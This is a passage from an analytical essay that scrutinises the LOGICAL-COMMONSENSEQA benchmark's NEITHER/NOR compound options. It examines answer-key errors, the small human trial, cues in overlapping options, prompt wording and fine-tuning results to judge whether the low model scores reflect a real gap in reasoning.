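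But the argument may not extend from single sentences to NEITHER/NOR items. In the single-sentence experiments, the wrong answer is a word that the shortcut can directly make more likely, such as "frog". On a NEITHER/NOR item, the model has to produce a letter, and "B" has no natural association with glasses of wine or homeless children. The model must first connect each letter with the content of its option, and the shortcut would have to act at or before that step. The late layers that cause errors on single sentences may therefore be harmless, or even necessary, on NEITHER/NOR items.

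Running Zhou and colleagues' experiment on compound options would test the shortcut account. If switching off some late attention modules raised the NEITHER/NOR score without lowering the AND and OR scores, that would directly support the account.

The evidence so far favours negation over combination as the main cause of the collapse. Models often fail on options that contain a single "not" and nothing to combine, and they do well on AND, which joins two answers without negating them. The AND result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the highest-total rule also does well on AND.

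Negation isn't always a problem, however. When Junias and Pacheco had LLaMA-3.1-8B judge answers one at a time, it judged 83.0% of them correctly, even though one of its two choices was that the answer does not meet the requirement. That prompt states both the positive and negative versions, so a model only has to pick the one that fits, whereas a NEITHER/NOR item never states the positive version.

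### The same order in people

Junias and Pacheco note that language models find AND easiest, then OR, then NEITHER/NOR, as a theory of human reasoning predicts. According to this theory, developed by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues, people reason by building mental models, which are pictures of the situations in which a statement would be true, rather than by applying formal rules of logic. Reasoning gets harder as people have to keep more of these pictures in mind.

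"Tea AND coffee" fits one situation, in which both are available. "Tea OR coffee" is harder because a person has to consider three situations: only tea, only coffee, or both. Negation adds a different difficulty, because a person has to picture the thing and also remember that the statement rejects it. Junias and Pacheco describe NEITHER/NOR as the extreme case, which combines both difficulties.

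"NEITHER tea NOR coffee" fits only one situation, in which both are missing, so counting situations would make it as easy as AND. The prediction that NEITHER/NOR is the hardest therefore depends entirely on how much extra work the negation causes.

Even if people find the operators hard in this order, models may not do so for the same reason. A model following the highest-total rule would show nearly the same order without keeping track of any situations. The errors don't distinguish the two causes, because a person who pictured both answers but forgot that both were negated would also choose the plausible pair. Junias and Pacheco say that the psychological studies do not imply that models reason as humans do.

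The paper's trial with people doesn't clearly show the predicted order either. People answered ten items per condition and got nine right on AND, seven on OR, seven on NEITHER/NOR and nine on MIXED. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the trial is too small to show whether people find NEITHER/NOR harder than OR.

The answer key may also make NEITHER/NOR look harder than it is. After the annotators had settled their disagreements about the single answers, Junias and Pacheco checked how often the labels of the compound items still held. They held for 96.4% of OR items, 89.2% of AND items and only 73.6% of NEITHER/NOR items. A NEITHER/NOR option fails if people find even one of its "bad" answers acceptable. If the key used for scoring still contains these errors, someone who reasoned perfectly could lose about a quarter of the points on NEITHER/NOR.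 That is far too little to explain a score of 13.9%, but it could easily explain why people got only seven out of ten.

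## Whether compound options measure commonsense reasoning

A score of 14% on NEITHER/NOR items is evidence that a model lacks common sense only if the answer key is sound and the model could tell what the options meant. Knowing whether people do better also helps. A high score, like those of the fine-tuned models, is impressive only if the model had no easier way to get it. LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA has problems on all these points, some much more serious than others.

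### Errors in the answer key

After annotators had corrected the labels of the single answers for 250 test questions, Junias and Pacheco checked how many compound items still had the right label:

| Condition | Label still right | Faulty items out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 89.2% | 27 |
| OR | 96.4% | 9 |
| MIXED | 88.4% | 29 |
| NEITHER/NOR | 73.6% | 66 |

These percentages seem to cover only the gold option, although the paper doesn't specify this. Wrong OR options and right NEITHER/NOR options both join two implausible answers. People accepted at least one of the two answers in 26.4% of the right NEITHER/NOR options, so they should do the same in about a quarter of the wrong OR options, which would make those options right. Each OR item has three wrong options, so the OR figure would be far below 96.4% if the check had covered them.

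If errors in different answers are independent, the AND and NEITHER/NOR figures imply that people rejected about 6% of the answers labelled plausible and accepted about 14% of those labelled implausible. At the second rate, people would reject both answers in a pair labelled implausible 74% of the time (0.86²). Together, the two rates predict 96.1% for OR, almost exactly the reported figure. GPT-4o-mini wrote the implausible answers as near misses, so it isn't surprising that some of them are plausible.

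On the same assumption, about 44% of OR items have at least one extra right option. Errors probably cluster in ambiguous questions, which would lower that figure, but not below about 25%. Answering such an item requires picking the best of several acceptable options, which is the single-answer task the benchmark was meant to improve on.

The true error rates may be higher still, because the annotators saw each label before judging it, and they came from the researchers' own lab, as Junias and Pacheco disclose in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) published with the paper.

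Items without a sound gold option could explain little of the NEITHER/NOR collapse for the open models. LLaMA-3.1-8B got 13.9% of the NEITHER/NOR items right. Even if all its right answers fell on the 73.6% of items with a sound gold option, it would have scored only 18.9% on those, still below the 25% expected from guessing. On the same assumption, LLaMA-3.3-70B would have scored 19.0%. The same collapse occurred on LOGICAL-SATA, where people had labelled the answers.

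The faulty labels matter more for the best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. It got 39.9% right overall, so its score on the correctly labeled items could be anywhere from 18% to 54%. That range makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved on negated options.

### Which labels the scores use

Despite its name, the "human-validated" half of the test set, which people checked, almost certainly wasn't scored with the corrected labels. Junias and Pacheco never state which labels they used, but the fine-tuned models' scores are too high to have been calculated with the corrected ones.

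Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B matched the original key on 93.2% of NEITHER/NOR items in the unchecked half, so it departed from that key on 6.8%. If it departed from the original key equally often in the checked half, where the key was corrected on 26.4% of items, it could score at most 80.4% against the corrected key. That limit is the sum of the 73.6% of items whose answers hadn't changed and the 6.8% where its departures could have matched the corrections. Its actual score was 89.6%, which is above the limit.

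The same calculation gives a limit of 80.4% for Flan-T5-base, which scored 89.2%, and 84.4% for DeBERTa-v3-base, which scored 84.8%. DeBERTa's result is within sampling error of its limit, but reaching it would have required every departure to be lucky. The team did not simply drop the faulty items, since 89.6% is exactly 224 out of 250.

People checked this half of the test set, but the scores still reflect GPT-4o-mini's labels. This doesn't make the open models' results look better, because the calculation for the sound items already assumed the original answer key, but it affects how to interpret the fine-tuning results.

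### Ten items per condition

A benchmark that people couldn't do either would be a poor test of common sense. Here are the results of the small human trial next to the zero-shot accuracy of two models:

| | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ten items each) | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 82.5% | 69.8% | 39.9% | 62.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 42.7% |

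Seven right out of ten leaves the true rate very uncertain. Junias and Pacheco concede that the trial was small but argue that people's accuracy doesn't collapse as the models' does.

That conclusion holds for the weaker models. If people's true accuracy on NEITHER/NOR items were 13.9%, the same as LLaMA-3.1-8B's, they would get seven or more out of ten right less than once in 10,000 trials. If it were 39.9%, the same as Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's, they would do so about 5% of the time. The trial is therefore only borderline evidence that people beat the best model on NEITHER/NOR items, and they did no better than that model on OR items.

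LOGICAL-SATA provides some further support. Two people answered 40 items each, ten per condition, and got 67 of their 80 answers right. Junias and Pacheco don't report these scores by condition, but even if all 13 errors were on NEITHER/NOR items, the two participants would have got 7 of those 20 answers right, or 35%, compared with 16.0% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The participants agreed on 75% of items. However, one of them was an author of the paper and so knew exactly what the operators meant.

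The paper doesn't say whether the people in the first trial knew this too. This matters because if someone explained NEITHER/NOR to them, they had help that the models didn't get. A proper baseline would give people the same instructions as the models and collect around 320 answers per condition, enough to measure a rate of 70% to within five points.

### What the fine-tuned models learned

Fine-tuning nearly eliminates the collapse. These are the accuracies on the human-validated half:

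| Fine-tuned model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 87.6% | 87.2% | 84.8% | 82.4% |
| Flan-T5-base | 92.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 94.4% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

Junias and Pacheco infer that the task is learnable and that the earlier failures reflect "inference-time limitations rather than dataset artifacts". The first inference is fair. The training items come from 2,999 questions and the test items from 500 others, so the models can't have memorised the answers. A LLaMA model that goes from 13.9% to 89.6% on NEITHER/NOR must have learned something that carries over to new questions.

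Better scores after training don't rule out an artifact, because a model can learn an artifact from its training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote and labelled the answers in both the training and test sets. If its plausible answers differ in style from its implausible ones, a model could learn that difference and do well without judging whether each answer makes sense.

The faulty NEITHER/NOR items provide a partial check. Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B got 224 of the 250 items right by the original key, but only 184 items have a gold option that people accept. It must therefore have chosen the gold option on at least 40 of the 66 items where people think that option is wrong. This looks like imitation of GPT-4o-mini, but a model with good judgment might also choose those options, because the gold pair can be the least plausible of the four pairs even if one of its answers is acceptable.

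To guard against easy cues, the instructions to GPT-4o-mini required answers of consistent length and prohibited explanatory phrasing. Junias and Pacheco also found that 70% of all two-word sequences in the atomic answers were distinct, so GPT-4o-mini didn't keep writing the same phrases. But this measure pools all the answers, so it wouldn't reveal differences between plausible and implausible ones, such as the plausible answers tending to be more general.

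A better check would be to fine-tune a model on the options alone. Without the question, nobody can know whether "local events" is a good answer, so a score well above 25% would show that the options contain clues to the correct choice. Another would be to fine-tune on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA and test on LOGICAL-SATA, whose labels were made without GPT-4o-mini. If the NEITHER/NOR score stayed high, the model would have learned how to use the operator. Junias and Pacheco report neither test, so for now the fine-tuning results are good evidence that the models can learn the format but weak evidence about their common sense.

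### Clues in overlapping options

Exam writers used compound options long before language models existed. They call questions with options like "A and B" complex multiple choice, or Type K, and researchers have studied the format's difficulty, its reliability and the clues it gives to the correct answer.

Overlap between the options gives clues to the answer. In the AND version of the question about where Sammy might go to find people, quiet retreats appear in options A and C, and sports arenas in C and D. Only B, which combines local events and social venues, contains neither.

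Someone who rejects two of the item's five different answers, quiet retreats and sports arenas, has therefore eliminated A, C and D. The answer must then be B, and they can reach it without any opinion on local events, social venues or train platforms.

In the NEITHER/NOR version of the question, by contrast, every wrong option contains either local events or social venues. Anyone who recognises that these are good places to find people can eliminate three options and choose "NEITHER sports arenas NOR train platforms" without deciding whether those two are bad. The format was supposed to measure whether a test-taker can judge that neither answer is plausible, but it doesn't require that judgment. The models' failure is also more striking because recognising good answers is what they do best.

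#### Counting repeats

Some clues can help a model choose an answer without judging the content of the options. Junias and Pacheco found that the logical form of the options determines the answer in only 4.3% of the human-validated items, nearly all of them OR items. But they counted only items where the form makes the answer certain, and a model can also benefit from clues that make an answer likely.

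In an OR item, every wrong option consists of two implausible answers, so a plausible answer can appear only in the gold option. The four implausible answers have to fill all six places in the wrong options and often repeat. This suggests a simple rule of choosing the option with the most answers that appear nowhere else in the item, and guessing if there is a tie.

If the program draws its pairs at random, this rule gets 61% of OR items right without using the question or the meaning of the answers, compared with 25% for guessing. Random drawing seems a reasonable assumption, since it implies that 20% of OR items can be answered from logical form alone, and the actual figure is 42 out of 250, or 17%. The clue is weaker in AND items, where a plausible answer appears 1.3 times on average and an implausible one 1.0 times.

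A model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark is unlikely to count repeated answers, so this doesn't cast much doubt on the zero-shot scores. A fine-tuned model could easily learn to do it. Junias and Pacheco didn't test for this, but DeBERTa is a useful comparison because it scores each option separately and so can't detect that an answer appears in several of them. Flan-T5 and LLaMA process all four options together.

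On the unchecked half of the test set, fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 88.0% on OR, while Flan-T5 scored 97.6% and LLaMA 97.2%. Flan-T5 and LLaMA led DeBERTa by nine or ten points on OR but only four or five on AND. One would expect this difference if the two models had learned to use repeats, but seeing the options side by side could also help in other ways, and the models differ in size and design.

DeBERTa couldn't use repeats but still reached 82% to 88% in the human-validated half, which also counts against the idea that repeats explain most of the fine-tuned scores. It scores options independently and gets 82.4% even on MIXED items, which contradicts Junias and Pacheco's claim that a model can't succeed that way.

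#### Strong and weak candidates

A hard exam question isn't necessarily a bad one. Exam researchers also want to know whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. Tam and colleagues describe the usual measure, the discrimination index:

*D* = (*U* − *L*) / *N*

Here *U* is the number of candidates in the top-scoring 27% who answer correctly, *L* is the number in the bottom 27% who do, and *N* is the size of each group. An index above 0.20 is acceptable, and one above 0.30 or 0.40 is very good. Questions in an unusual format can have a high index. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by Rich and Johanson in which exam questions had an index of 0.584 without "None of the above" and 0.581 with it.

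A very crude discrimination index for compound options can be calculated by treating the largest LLaMA model in the follow-up paper as the strong candidate and the smallest as the weak one. Their scores differ by 32 points on AND, an index of 0.32, but by only 6 points on NEITHER/NOR, an index of 0.06. By exam standards, the AND items are good at telling these models apart and the NEITHER/NOR items are nearly useless. When almost everybody fails a question, it may be because nobody has the ability it tests, but exam writers would first check whether the candidates had understood it.

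### An odd way to answer a question

A NEITHER/NOR option is an odd reply to "Where might he go?", which calls for a place, and the zero-shot prompt contains no explanation of the operators. A model that chooses the option with the most likely places may be answering the question as written.

The most serious objection to the NEITHER/NOR results seems to be that models may misunderstand the instructions. This would lead them to choose the most plausible pair, as they do, but so would ignoring the operator. The objection applies much less to AND and OR options, because the pairs in their gold options do include places where Sammy might go.

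Tam and colleagues provide evidence that wording can have effects of this size. They replaced the right option in exam questions with one of several phrases that mean roughly the same thing, and measured how often models chose it:

| Phrase | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| No valid options | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
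| None of the above | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

LLaMA's score with the best phrase is more than double its score with the worst. Its knowledge of the exam subjects can't have changed, so a low score with one phrase isn't a good measure of whether it can reject a set of wrong answers. "NEITHER … NOR" may be an unusually good or bad phrase, but nobody has tried the alternatives on compound options.

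The main reply is that solved examples should have cleared up any misunderstanding but didn't. This is weak evidence on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, because two of the three NEITHER/NOR examples have doubtful gold answers. The LOGICAL-SATA results are stronger evidence because that benchmark's labels come from people. Junias and Pacheco report that three solved examples lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's NEITHER/NOR score from 15.2 to 11.0 and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 18.9 to 9.8. If the 70B model had only needed to see how the format works, its score should have risen.

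Still, three examples may be too few to overcome a strong tendency to answer the question directly, and models have to infer the rule from them. Fine-tuning on 2,999 NEITHER/NOR items did fix the problem, but that result fits equally well whether the models learned a convention or acquired a skill they had lacked.

The task would be clearer if the question were "Which of these statements is correct?" and the options were full sentences, such as "Neither sports arenas nor train platforms would be a good place for Sammy to find people." A model that still chose the most plausible pair would have a problem with negation. If its score instead rose close to its AND score, the original wording would have caused most of the collapse.

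### No room for working

Most of the published scores come from models that could reply only with a letter. This kept them from thinking before they answered, as people can and as models can in ordinary use, so the scores measure quick judgment.

Preventing small models from writing out their reasoning doesn't seem to matter much. When Junias and Pacheco had five models write out their reasoning on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, the NEITHER/NOR score of the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 11.4 to 16.0, while that of Ministral-8B fell from 16.3 to 14.1. Even the best of the five, LLaMA-3.3-70B, scored no better than guessing.

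However, these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and none was built to reason at length. The 70B model also gained the most from writing out its reasoning, which suggests that stronger models might gain more. The reply therefore applies to the models Junias and Pacheco tested, but it doesn't answer the objection for current ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

The claim that CommonsenseQA overestimates reasoning depends on comparing LLaMA-3.1-8B's 72.2% on that test with its lower scores on the new benchmark's compound options. But the two benchmarks differ in more than format, since the new one also has new answers and one fewer option per question.

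The scores also depend on how the model's answers are generated. The first paper reports single runs that always take the model's most likely output, and gives LLaMA-3.1-8B a macro-F1 of 62.2 on OR. The follow-up paper sampled each answer from the model's probabilities and averaged five runs, which gave 54.4 on the same items. The drop from CommonsenseQA to OR is therefore 10 points using the first score and 18 using the second.

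A fairer comparison would keep the questions and atomic answers the same and change only how the options present them. Each question in LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA has three plausible and four implausible answers, which is just enough to build four kinds of item:

| | Choose what fits | Choose what doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | one plausible answer, three implausible | one implausible answer, three plausible |
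| Pairs | both answers plausible (AND) | both answers implausible (NEITHER/NOR) |

Every item has four options, so guessing scores 25% on every version and the raw scores are comparable. The two single-answer versions would need different questions, such as "Where might he go?" and "Which of these is not a place where he might go?" The pairs would use the full-sentence wording.

If scores were lower in the bottom row than in the top, that would mean joining answers is hard in itself, though part of the drop would come from having more answers to judge. Lower scores in the right column than in the left would suggest that negation is the difficulty. If only the NEITHER/NOR items produced low scores, the difficulty would be in joining and negating answers at once, which is closest to what Junias and Pacheco argue. The top left version is a single-answer test built from the same material as the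 compound options, so it could replace CommonsenseQA as the baseline.

The test should use only questions for which people confirmed all seven labels. If the label errors are independent, about 115 of the 250 checked questions qualify, and more do if the errors cluster. A sample of 115 has a sampling error of about plus or minus nine points, so it is precise enough to explain a drop to 14% but not to settle whether OR is harder than AND. The list of data files that Junias and Pacheco released with their code doesn't include the corrected labels, so another team might have to ask them for the labels or repeat the check.
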